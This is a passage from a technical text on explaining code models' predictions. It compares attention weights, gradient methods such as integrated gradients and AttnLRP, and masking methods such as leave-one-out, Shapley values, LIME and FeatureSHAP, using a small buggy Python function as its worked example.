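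"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed tests that take the whole trained model into account. One test fixes all the attention weights at equal values and trains the rest of the network. On some datasets this reduced accuracy by almost nothing, which means that attention contributed little there and that those datasets could not show whether attention weights explain predictions. Another test trains a complete second model to give the same predictions with different attention weights. A third uses the weights from each model in a much simpler network that processes each word separately. The original model's weights helped the simple network more than the second model's adversarial weights did, which suggests that the original weights carried real information about the task.

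"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less than their titles suggest. In the first, Jain and Wallace showed that one cannot infer the reason for a model's decision from a heat map of its attention weights. In the second, Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make the weights arbitrary. The first finding matters more to users of a vulnerability detector, because a highlighted line is usually presented as the reason for the warning. A security team that only wants to know which lines to inspect first can use a noisy indicator, provided that it ranks lines better than line length does.

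It is unclear how far these experiments apply to code models. A recurrent network with one attention layer has a single set of weights, placed just before the output. CodeBERT has 144 sets and StarCoder 1,920, and information blocked in one head can often pass through another. Changing a single head should therefore affect the output even less than changing the weights did in the 2019 experiments. Changing all heads at once would do far more damage, because tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention. If every weight were fixed at an equal value, every position would receive the same mixture. A test like Wiegreffe and Pinter's would have to fix the heads of a code model one at a time or in small groups, then check whether the heads that affect the detector's output are the ones whose weights are summed to rank lines.

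## Gradient attribution

Gradient methods work backwards from the target score through the whole network, so their results, unlike attention weights, refer to one particular output. In training, a backward pass computes how the error would change with each parameter. Gradient methods use the same calculation but continue it to the input, to compute how the target score would change with each number in a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer.

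### Saliency and input times gradient

Let $F$ be the target score and $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} F$ is a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding. Saliency reduces it to a single score by taking its length:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} F \rVert$$

Computing the saliency of every token takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the program is. Because saliency is a gradient norm, it is never negative and, like an attention weight, doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers $F$. It also measures only how steeply $F$ changes near the current embedding, not how much that embedding contributed.

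Input times gradient, at the same cost, gives a score with a sign:

$$g_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} F$$

In a linear model, the product of an input and its gradient is exactly what that input adds to the output. In a neural network, the product estimates a token's contribution as the change in output between the zero vector and the token's embedding, assuming the gradient stays constant between them.

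The choice of target score affects both methods. Suppose the detector uses the logistic function to turn a raw score $z$ into the probability $p$ of "buggy". The gradient of $p$ is then $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$. This factor is 0.056 at the detector's probability of 0.94 and 0.001 at 0.999. It doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a function, because it scales them all equally. But for the same gradient of $z$, a token looks over fifty times less relevant in a function with a probability of 0.999 than in one with 0.94, so comparisons between functions should use $z$.

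### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero at an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate this with

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient and input times gradient are both 0, even though the change in $x$ accounts for the entire difference between $f(0) = 0$ and $f(2) = 1$.

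This can easily happen in code because names repeat. For example, `subtotal` occurs four times in `sum_list`. If two occurrences are enough to bring the detector close to its maximum, a small change to any one of the four has almost no effect on its output. All four then get gradients near zero, even though the name is the reason for that output.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is integrated gradients. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "absent", and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

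$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is a single number in the input, so a token's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding. In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

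Implementations approximate the integral with an average over $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Using 100 points requires about 100 times as many backward passes as saliency.

### What completeness guarantees

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

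$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. If the baseline gives "buggy" a probability of 0.10, the scores for `sum_list` must sum to 0.84. A large deviation means that $m$ is too small, so the sum is a useful check on the arithmetic, but not on whether the scores are assigned to the right tokens.

Suppose the detector reacts to `sub` and `total` only in combination. Let $a$ and $b$ represent all occurrences of `sub` and `total`, respectively, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with the rest of the function fixed. As an invented example, let the output be $F = 0.20 + 0.74ab$. Integrated gradients restores both pieces together and gives each 0.37. Restoring `sub` first and `total` second would give `sub` 0 and `total` 0.74. Both results are complete, since the attributions sum to the total change in output, 0.74. Removing either piece from the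 full function lowers the output by 0.74, twice what integrated gradients assigns to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same values. They also concede that the choice between methods can be subjective. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging over the two orders of restoring the inputs gives half to each.

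Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) give a more general negative result. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. A method is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear. This failure need not occur for every model, but completeness cannot replace a test on changed programs.

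### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but replaces the derivatives with its own rules. It treats the target score as a quantity of relevance and shares it out layer by layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle as conservation: the relevances in each layer sum to the output score. In a linear layer, unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i W_{ij}$ to unit $j$ and receives a matching share of its relevance:

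$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function, which transforms each unit separately, whereas a gradient would be multiplied by the function's slope, which could shrink it to zero.

Attention needs further rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights $A$ and the values $V$. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supplied them. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the steps. Half the relevance of each product goes to the attention weight and half to the value. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax, the function that makes each row of weights sum to 1:

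$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\left(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\right)$$

The softmax computes the weights from $Z$, the scaled products of queries and keys. In the last step, half of the relevance of each $Z_{ji}$ goes to the query and half to the key.

In the earlier example of a single head, `+` had a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2, so it added 0.4. If the vectors are single numbers and relevance equals output, AttnLRP gives 0.2 to the weight and 0.2 to the value. Input times gradient gives 0.4 to each, which counts the product twice. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all 0.4 to the value. A token like `len` therefore gets no credit under CP-LRP for directing attention to `+`, but can get some under AttnLRP through the queries and keys.

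*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the calculation as input times a modified gradient, $R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x F$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This takes only one backward pass, with altered rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers.

Achtibat et al. report attributions more faithful than those of existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, none of them built specifically for code. You et al. found a weakness in the equal split: the attributions it gives can depend on how a network groups multiplications. Their example is $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The table lists their figures, with the gradient methods added.

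| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Input times gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Equal split, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Setting one input to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The two equal-split rows describe the same function but give different inputs the highest score. This does not prove that AttnLRP's scores for CodeBERT are arbitrary, because the softmax between $Z$ and $V$ rules out the simplest regrouping. You et al. claim only that standard attention may have the same problem.

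They also compared both variants on BERT, a text model, using two film-review datasets. CP-LRP agreed better with the effect of leaving out single tokens, even though AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete tokens by rank. Ignoring the route through the attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers. A more detailed treatment of attention is therefore not always more accurate, and both variants need testing on the code model being studied.

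### Points that correspond to no program

Halfway between a zero baseline and `sum_list`, every token's embedding is halved. No token in the vocabulary has half the embedding of `+`, so the network computes an output for an input that doesn't correspond to any program, even a broken one.

These outputs matter because completeness fixes only the total attribution, and the gradients at the intermediate points divide that total among the tokens. As an invented example, suppose the detector's output stays at 0.10 for the first 40 per cent of the path, rises to 0.90 by the halfway mark and then rises slowly to 0.94. About 95 per cent of the total attribution then comes from a tenth of the path, where the input is a blend unlike anything in the training data.

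The intermediate inputs used by integrated gradients are less of a problem for image models, because a photograph at half brightness is still a photograph. Halving the embedding of `+` gives a vector that does not represent an operator. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid text input, but defend it as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. This assumption needs checking for each code model, since a bracket is common but can change the whole syntax tree. They also criticise a rival method because its mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike any training data and so cause artefacts, but the same objection applies to the points on their own straight line from baseline to input.

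### Which baseline?

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding as the baseline. Pintore and colleagues give the example of a sequence of padding tokens, which bring short inputs up to a fixed length. For a model like CodeBERT, another candidate is the mask token, which hides words in pre-training. The table, in which all numbers are invented, shows how the choice of baseline could change the explanation of the detector's 0.94.

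| Baseline | Output at baseline | `sub` and `total` | `+` and `1` | All other tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Padding tokens | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Mask tokens | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.24 |

With a padding baseline, the remaining tokens, mostly keywords and brackets, get the most credit because the program is compared with an empty input. With a mask-token baseline, the same tokens count against the label "buggy". All the rows are valid, but they compare the program with different inputs, so an attribution map is incomplete without its baseline.

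Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline input that carries no signal and has a score near zero. These requirements conflict for a detector with two labels, because a probability near zero for "buggy" is a confident prediction of "not buggy", whereas a probability of 0.5 favors neither label.

### A small step is not a replacement

Replacing `+` with `-` moves the embedding by $d = e_{-} - e_{+}$, and the gradient gives an estimate of the resulting change in the target score, $d \cdot \nabla_{e_{+}} F$. Saliency does not depend on $d$. For example, if embeddings had two dimensions, the gradient at `+` were $(0, 3)$ and $d$ were $(1, 0)$, saliency would be 3 but the estimated change would be 0, because the gradient would be perpendicular to $d$.

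The prediction can also be wrong, because $d$ is a long step and the gradient only describes how the output changes at its start. A detector's gradient could be near zero at both operators even if it gives 0.94 for one and 0.30 for the other.

The size of the step also doesn't reflect what the edit does to the program, because the definition of a gradient doesn't involve the program's behavior. Changing `1` to `0` on line 3 repairs `sum_list`. Changing `+` to `-` replaces the crash with a loop that skips the last number. Renaming `subtotal` everywhere doesn't affect how the program runs.

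Integrated gradients can use the version with `-` as its baseline. All other tokens are then identical in the input and the baseline, so they score zero, and `+` gets the entire difference in output. But running the detector on both versions gives the same number without gradients. For single replacements, the gradient is more useful as a filter. One backward pass predicts the effect of every possible replacement, and the analyst can then run the detector on the most promising ones.

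### Integrated gradients on early code models

*A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied integrated gradients to eight models, two that read tokens and six that use the syntax tree. The models were tiny by later standards, with 66,000 to 1.9 million parameters for a vocabulary of 1,000 entries. Their tasks were to sort C programs by the problem each solves, recognise Java methods with similar functions, and find Java code that matches a query.

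Han and colleagues used zero vectors as the baseline and checked whether the models' outputs were neutral. For pairs of methods, neutral meant a probability of similarity near zero. Most models came close, but an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.38. On the search task, where a similarity of zero was neutral, the LSTM averaged 0.36. The paper concludes that the baseline generally works for all models, but the LSTM's results don't support this.

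For program classification, neutral meant equal probabilities for all 104 problems. A chi-square test did not reject this for any model, but it may have been unable to. The test is meant for counts, and their description suggests that they entered average probabilities, which sum to 1. The statistic then cannot exceed 103, even if a model puts all its probability on one problem, and rejection at the usual 5 per cent level requires about 128.

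In a program that reverses the digits of a number, the `for` statement had high attribution scores in three of the four models that classified the program correctly, and scores near zero in three of the four that misclassified it. Across all programs for the same problem, both control statements and expressions had high scores in the two most accurate models. Han and colleagues infer that good performance depends on capturing such key tokens.

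The pattern is suggestive, but it covers only eight models, and the attribution analysis did not test whether removing the `for` statement makes the successful models fail. The target score is also questionable, because the paper describes it as the sum of the differences between the two output vectors. For probabilities this sum is always zero, so the paper presumably uses raw scores, but summing over all 104 does not isolate the score for the problem that the model chose.

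### Gradients for program generation

Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, studied code review, repair, translation and generation from text. For attribution they chose the three best of eight models: CodeT5, CodeReviewer and CodeT5+, in versions with 12 layers. Their method, GradientExplainer, extends integrated gradients by drawing baselines at random from a set of reference inputs:

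$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The average is over random baselines $x'$ and random positions $\alpha$ on the path. It approximates SHAP values, which divide credit using a method from game theory. This variant needs the model's gradients, although Liu and colleagues call SHAP a black-box approach. It scores tokens in both the input and the output so far. In one example, the important tokens for generating `setTitle` were `setTitle` and `title` in the input and `void` in the output so far.

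Averaged over ten datasets, identifiers and keywords scored higher than operators and separators such as brackets. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recognise grammar and structure. Copying is a simpler explanation that fits as well, because a model that copies its input needs the names, which it cannot predict from the grammar. Copying was common on the review and repair datasets, where 20 to 64 per cent of CodeT5's outputs and 10 to 35 per cent of CodeT5+'s were identical to the input. The ranking could also depend on how the scores of split identifiers are combined.

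They then replaced the lowest-scoring tokens with placeholders. On a set of short Android functions, CodeT5+'s accuracy fell from 15.2 per cent to 9.19 per cent after one replacement and to 3 per cent after five. Replacing five random tokens or the five highest-scoring ones brought it almost to zero. On the short repair tasks and on generation from text, replacing the highest-scoring tokens reduced performance much more than replacing random ones. The scores are therefore informative, but low-scoring tokens still mattered considerably.

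The accuracy measure weakens both findings. An output counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. If a placeholder hides a name that must appear in the output and occurs nowhere else in the input, the model has to guess it. The experiment therefore partly measures how hard tokens are to guess rather than how much the original output depended on them.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

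In 2025, Pintore and colleagues applied integrated gradients and AttnLRP to vulnerability detectors built on CodeBERT and a small CodeT5. The code each method highlighted overlapped poorly with the labelled flaws. The models date from 2020 to 2022.

The detectors read at most 510 tokens of code, a limit that truncated about two in five of the vulnerable test functions. Code beyond the limit has no embedding and therefore no gradient, so neither method can find a flaw there. Pintore and colleagues also rescale the line scores to lie between 0 and 1. If they set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, lines with scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.6 become 0, 0.25 and 1, and a line with no influence gets a quarter of the maximum score. Using absolute values gave them very similar results, so signs probably mattered little overall.

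In September 2026, Arora and colleagues compared methods for attributing a model's output to its internal components, such as attention heads, rather than to input tokens. They replaced components' activations with those from a contrasting input and measured the effect on the output. Their own method, which learns to rank components by training on such replacements, beat input times gradient, integrated gradients and AttnLRP. They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on grammar, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Their method had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of replacement used in the test, and the comparison does not establish which gradient method best ranks the tokens of a program.

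## Masking and deleting input tokens

Masking changes the input and runs the model again, so it measures the model's actual output, whereas a gradient predicts how the output would respond to a small change. Masking requires many extra runs, and it tests the model on altered programs that nobody would write.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest form of masking deletes one token at a time. The leave-one-out score of token $i$ is the resulting drop in the target score:

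$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. An input of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs, so the 35 tokens of `sum_list` take 36 runs.

The invented detector used so far relied on the name `subtotal`. Suppose a second detector, also invented, does respond to the bug. It gives the label "buggy" these probabilities (invented as well), depending on line 3:

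| Line 3 | Deleted | Valid Python? | "Buggy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for i in range(len(xs) + 1):` | nothing | yes | 0.9 |
| `for i in range(len(xs) 1):` | `+` | no | 0.7 |
| `for i in range(len(xs) +):` | `1` | no | 0.7 |
| `for i in range(len(xs)):` | `+` and `1` | yes | 0.1 |

Leave-one-out gives `+` and `1` a score of 0.2 each, for a total of 0.4, but deleting both tokens lowers the probability by 0.8. The totals differ because the tokens interact: the effect of deleting one depends on whether the other is still there. If the detector had kept both broken versions at 0.9, each token would have scored zero and the bug would not have shown up in the attribution.

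Deleting tokens in pairs would detect this interaction, but `sum_list` has 595 pairs and 6,545 triples, and nobody knows in advance how many tokens interact.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, accounts for interactions between tokens by averaging. When tokens are added to the program one at a time, each addition can change the target score. A token's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

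With the other 33 tokens fixed, `+` and `1` can be added in two orders. Adding `+` first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, a gain of 0.6. Adding it second raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, a gain of 0.2. The attribution for `+` is the average of these gains, 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.4 for `1`, so the two attributions sum to the whole change of 0.8.

For any number of tokens, the formula, as *Genshin* (2024) gives it for text classifiers, is

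$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, and $S$ is a set of tokens already present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$.

Shapley values are complete in the same sense as integrated gradients, and they hide interactions in the same way. Suppose a different detector gave both broken versions 0.5. Deleting either token would then lower the score by 0.4 whether or not the other was present, so there would be no interaction. Each token's Shapley value would still be 0.4, but its leave-one-out value would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. It is worth computing both, because a gap between them reveals an interaction that neither shows alone.

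Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of tokens. The 35 tokens in `sum_list` have $2^{35}$ subsets, about 34 billion. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the values from a sample of these subsets. Khati and colleagues estimate that KernelSHAP, a common version, needs about $2p + 2048$ model runs for $p$ tokens. That would be 2,118 runs for `sum_list` and 3,048 for an input of 500 tokens.

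### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route. Their method, LIME, approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. For code, it deletes random sets of tokens, records the output for each altered program, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\left(F(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\right)^2$$

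Each $z$ is an altered program, with $z_i = 1$ if token $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for programs closer to the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of token $i$.

LIME with equal weights on the four versions of line 3 gives `+` and `1` coefficients of 0.4 each, the same as their Shapley values. If the original has weight 1, the two single deletions 0.5 each and the double deletion 0.1, both coefficients fall to 0.28. As the double deletion's weight approaches zero, they approach 0.2, the leave-one-out score. These coefficients differ only because the analyst changed how much each version counts as "near" the original, and nothing about the detector determines which weighting is right. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

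LIME has a built-in check, since one can compare the linear model's predictions with the real outputs. With the unequal weights, the linear model predicts 0.37 for the repaired function, while the detector gives 0.1. An error that large suggests that tokens interact.

The user chooses the number of runs, but fitting coefficients for 35 tokens and an intercept requires at least 36 altered programs, and usually many more. The user also chooses which model output to fit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a linear model can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of probabilities. Fitting the raw score before it is converted to a probability avoids this problem, but the coefficients then measure changes in that score rather than in the probability the user sees.

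### When the altered program does not parse

Two of the four versions of line 3 are not valid Python. If the detector was trained only on valid syntax, it never learned how to handle `len(xs) 1`. Its output of 0.7 could be a response to the loop bound or the syntax error, or it could be close to arbitrary. Inputs unlike the training data are called off-distribution, and most deletions from a program produce them. This is less of a problem in English prose, where a sentence often still makes sense after a word is removed.

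The two methods depend differently on the broken versions. Let $a$ be the probability with only `1` deleted and $b$ the probability with only `+` deleted.

| Token | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | $0.9 - b$ | $0.4 + (a-b)/2$ |
| `1` | $0.9 - a$ | $0.4 - (a-b)/2$ |

Leave-one-out depends on the suspicion score the detector gives each broken program. In this two-token case, the Shapley value depends only on the difference between those two scores. If $a$ were 0.5 instead of 0.7, leave-one-out would give `+` 0.2 and `1` 0.4, and the Shapley values would be 0.3 and 0.5. `1` would look more important than `+` only because the detector gave a dangling operator a lower score than a missing one.

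This example is a mild case, since half of its programs are valid. When all 35 tokens are included, the Shapley formula gives equal weight to every number of tokens already present, from 0 to 34, so most of the programs in the average are fragments with many tokens missing. Shapley values handle interactions better than leave-one-out, but they rely far more on the model's output for these fragments.

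One control that would help separate the two effects is to delete a bracket from a function that has no bug and measure how much the probability of "buggy" changes. If it changes by 0.2, a leave-one-out score of 0.2 for `+` is no evidence that the detector used the loop bound.

### Three ways to keep the program intact

An alternative to deleting a token is to replace it. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, tried this on six models, including GPT-4, that write Python functions from English descriptions. They note that SHAP and LIME only delete tokens, which can change the meaning or structure of an input, and that both need many costly queries. So alongside SHAP they tested a method that uses BERT, a masked language model, to replace each token with a word that fits the context. BERT is trained to guess hidden words,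 so its replacements tend to look natural.

The same idea carries over to code, but it changes what the score means. Suppose the masked model replaces the `+` on line 3 with `-`. The line is valid again, but the loop now skips the last item, so a good detector would still output 0.9 and `+` would score zero. That score is a fair measure of whether `+` matters *compared with* `-`, but not of whether the faulty addition matters. Unless the method excludes the original token, a very good masked model might also guess `+` again, which would give zero too.

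Replacing the variable name `subtotal` only on line 5 gives a program that parses but may return a variable that doesn't exist. Replacing it everywhere avoids this, but then the score applies to the name rather than to any one token. The masked model may also tokenize `subtotal` differently from the detector, so the two need a common unit.

A second repair is to delete whole statements or nodes of the syntax tree. Replacing the node `len(xs) + 1` with its left part, `len(xs)`, turns the buggy program directly into the correct one and gives `+ 1` a joint score of 0.8. This method doesn't divide the credit between `+` and `1`, but that loses little because the division depended on two programs that Python rejects.

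Deleting larger nodes makes a change in the score harder to interpret. Deleting the whole loop, lines 3 and 4, leaves a valid function that always returns 0. This removes both the bug and everything the function was supposed to do, so a drop in the score could be due to either. Code that parses can also still be odd. Without `subtotal = 0`, for example, line 4 reads a variable that has no value yet.

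The third repair is to group tokens into features that mean something to a programmer, such as a requirement in a prompt or a block of code, and delete whole features. This takes fewer model runs because there are fewer features than tokens. But the result now depends on how a person or program draws the feature boundaries. If a model relies on half of one feature and half of another, scores for whole features can't show it.

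### Measuring a change in generated code

A detector outputs one number, so the effect of deleting a token is the change in that number. A generator may write a different program after each deletion, and there are several ways to measure the difference between programs.

With access to a model's probabilities, one can keep the output fixed and measure how much less likely it becomes when input tokens are masked or deleted. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. It computes a leave-one-out score for each word in a rule, except common ones such as "the", from the change in the log-probability of the entire target script.

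One study compared three ways of fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter model. It measured how similar their attribution scores were by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Over 79 rules, two methods that train only a small set of added parameters agreed with each other at 0.451 on average. They agreed less with full fine-tuning, at 0.288 and 0.293. So an attribution for one version of a model does not carry over to another, even if both come from the same base.

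It is less clear that the fine-tuning method caused the differences, because the paper does not compare two training runs that used the same method. The comparison of model sizes is weaker still, because it covers only 15 rules and the models come from more than one family. Shi and colleagues chose 15 because of the computing time, although they also present masking as a fast alternative to gradients. Leave-one-out takes one run per word, so a simple gradient needs less computation for long rules.

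Without access to the model's probabilities, one has to compare its output texts. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) has the model write a new response to each shortened prompt and compares it with the original response by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. BLEU, an older measure from machine translation, counts shared runs of tokens, usually one to four tokens long, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

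Token overlap is a poor guide to what code does. Suppose a generator has repaired `sum_list` correctly, but after a deletion in the prompt it writes `-` instead of `+` on line 4, so the function returns the negative of the sum. In the invented token split, 32 of 33 tokens still match, and BLEU is 0.92. Another deletion only makes the generator call the variable `acc` instead of `subtotal`, which doesn't change what the function does, but BLEU falls to 0.62. Scoring each deletion by the loss of overlap gives 0.08 for the first and 0.38 for the second, although only the first broke the function.

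*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax trees and data flow. These extra comparisons would hardly detect the swapped operator, because both versions of line 4 have a binary operation at the same place in the tree, and in both, the new `subtotal` takes its value from the old one and from `xs[i]`.

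The log-probability of the original text does reflect a change from `+` to `-`, because if the generator now prefers `-`, the probability of `+` at that step has fallen below one half. But it also falls when the generator switches to `acc`, so it too measures wording as well as behaviour.

Running the programs would measure behaviour directly. Vitale and colleagues reject a pass-or-fail comparison because the original and altered outputs may both fail, which would show no change. Comparing their return values could avoid this problem. For the list `[1, 2]`, the two versions return 3 and −3, which differ whether or not either is correct. This only works for outputs that run, and it requires a safe place to run them.

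### Sampling noise and repeated runs

Any method that samples subsets gives slightly different scores each time. In the running example, a random order gives `+` a score of either 0.6 or 0.2, so single draws have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over $m$ random orders has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.063 for 10 orders and 0.02 for 100. If two tokens differ by 0.02 after 100 orders, their ranking could easily flip when the sampling is repeated. Scoring all 35 tokens with 100 orders takes about 3,400 runs of the detector.

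For a prompt of $n$ tokens, TokenSHAP always includes the $n$ subsets that omit exactly one token, then adds random subsets according to a sampling ratio. A token's score is the average similarity of the responses to prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't. This differs slightly from the Shapley value even when every subset is included, because the averages weight all subsets equally, while the Shapley formula weights all subset *sizes* equally. For example, if an output needs three tokens together, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but TokenSHAP's difference is 1/4 before rescaling.

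At a sampling ratio of zero, TokenSHAP uses only single deletions and ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared lower ratios with the full calculation and found that a ratio of 0.2 could add noise without improving accuracy. The extra samples gave better results than single deletions only at ratios of 0.4 and above. For `sum_list`, a ratio of 0.4 would require almost 14 billion subsets, so the useful ratios are impractical at the level of tokens.

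Another test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they scored lower than the original words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Random scores should show no gap on average, so chance alone produced a gap about half the size of TokenSHAP's.

When a generator picks tokens at random, two responses to the same prompt can differ, so a deletion can seem to matter even when it has no effect. The remedy is to run the unchanged prompt several times and count a deletion only if it changes the response more than rerunning does. Always picking the most probable token removes most of this variation.

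A stable attribution can still be inaccurate. With a deterministic detector, leave-one-out assigns `+` a score of exactly 0.2 in every run but misses half of the joint effect.

### FeatureSHAP

Vitale and colleagues' own method, FeatureSHAP, applies this kind of scoring to groups of tokens. Its three replaceable parts are a splitter that divides the input into features, a modifier that deletes some of them, and a comparator that measures how similar the new output is to the original.

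The tests covered two Python tasks, writing code from descriptions in the BigCodeBench benchmark and summarising CodeSearchNet functions in English. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder (2024), in three sizes up to 32 billion parameters, and the closed GPT-4.1-nano (2025), the smallest of its family.

Another language model splits the descriptions. In ten repeated runs, it returned its most common split 86 per cent of the time on average, and for at least half of the prompts it never varied. In the worst case the figure was 20 per cent, and the attributions would then change from run to run because the units change. The model's splits were closer to a human annotator's than splits at full stops were, but that annotator was one of the paper's authors.

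For code, the splitter separates the function's declaration from its top-level statements. `sum_list` would have four features: the declaration, `subtotal = 0`, the whole loop, and `return subtotal`. The bug would share a score with the rest of the loop. Deleting the declaration would leave an indented body that Python rejects, so deleting a feature can produce an invalid program. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can produce off-distribution inputs and call this inherent to the approach.

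The main test adds an irrelevant feature to each prompt, either a nonsense sentence or a feature from another prompt. It keeps only the cases where the output stays exactly the same, then measures the added feature's share of the attribution, which totals 1. The test compares FeatureSHAP with random scores, with TokenSHAP scores summed over each feature's tokens, and, in the second setting, with a language model (GPT-5-mini) that rated each feature's importance directly. The table gives the range of mean scores over the four models, where lower is better.

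| Task and added feature | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Language model | Random | Prompts kept per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation, nonsense | 0.010–0.029 | 0.044–0.102 | not tested | 0.161–0.180 | 127–395 |
| Code generation, other prompt | 0.009–0.025 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 | 54–210 |
| Summaries, nonsense | 0.017–0.049 | 0.041–0.097 | not tested | 0.173–0.194 | 159–284 |
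| Summaries, other prompt | 0.017–0.035 | 0.049–0.123 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 | 119–186 |

FeatureSHAP clearly beats random scores and TokenSHAP, but the test gives it an advantage. The experiments used a sampling ratio of zero, which amounts to leaving out one feature at a time. Deleting the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, and the test includes only cases where the output is the same with or without that sentence. The measured effect of the deletion is therefore zero by construction, apart from any randomness in the model. TokenSHAP lacks this advantage because it deletes the sentence one token at a time, and a partly deleted sentence may well change the output.

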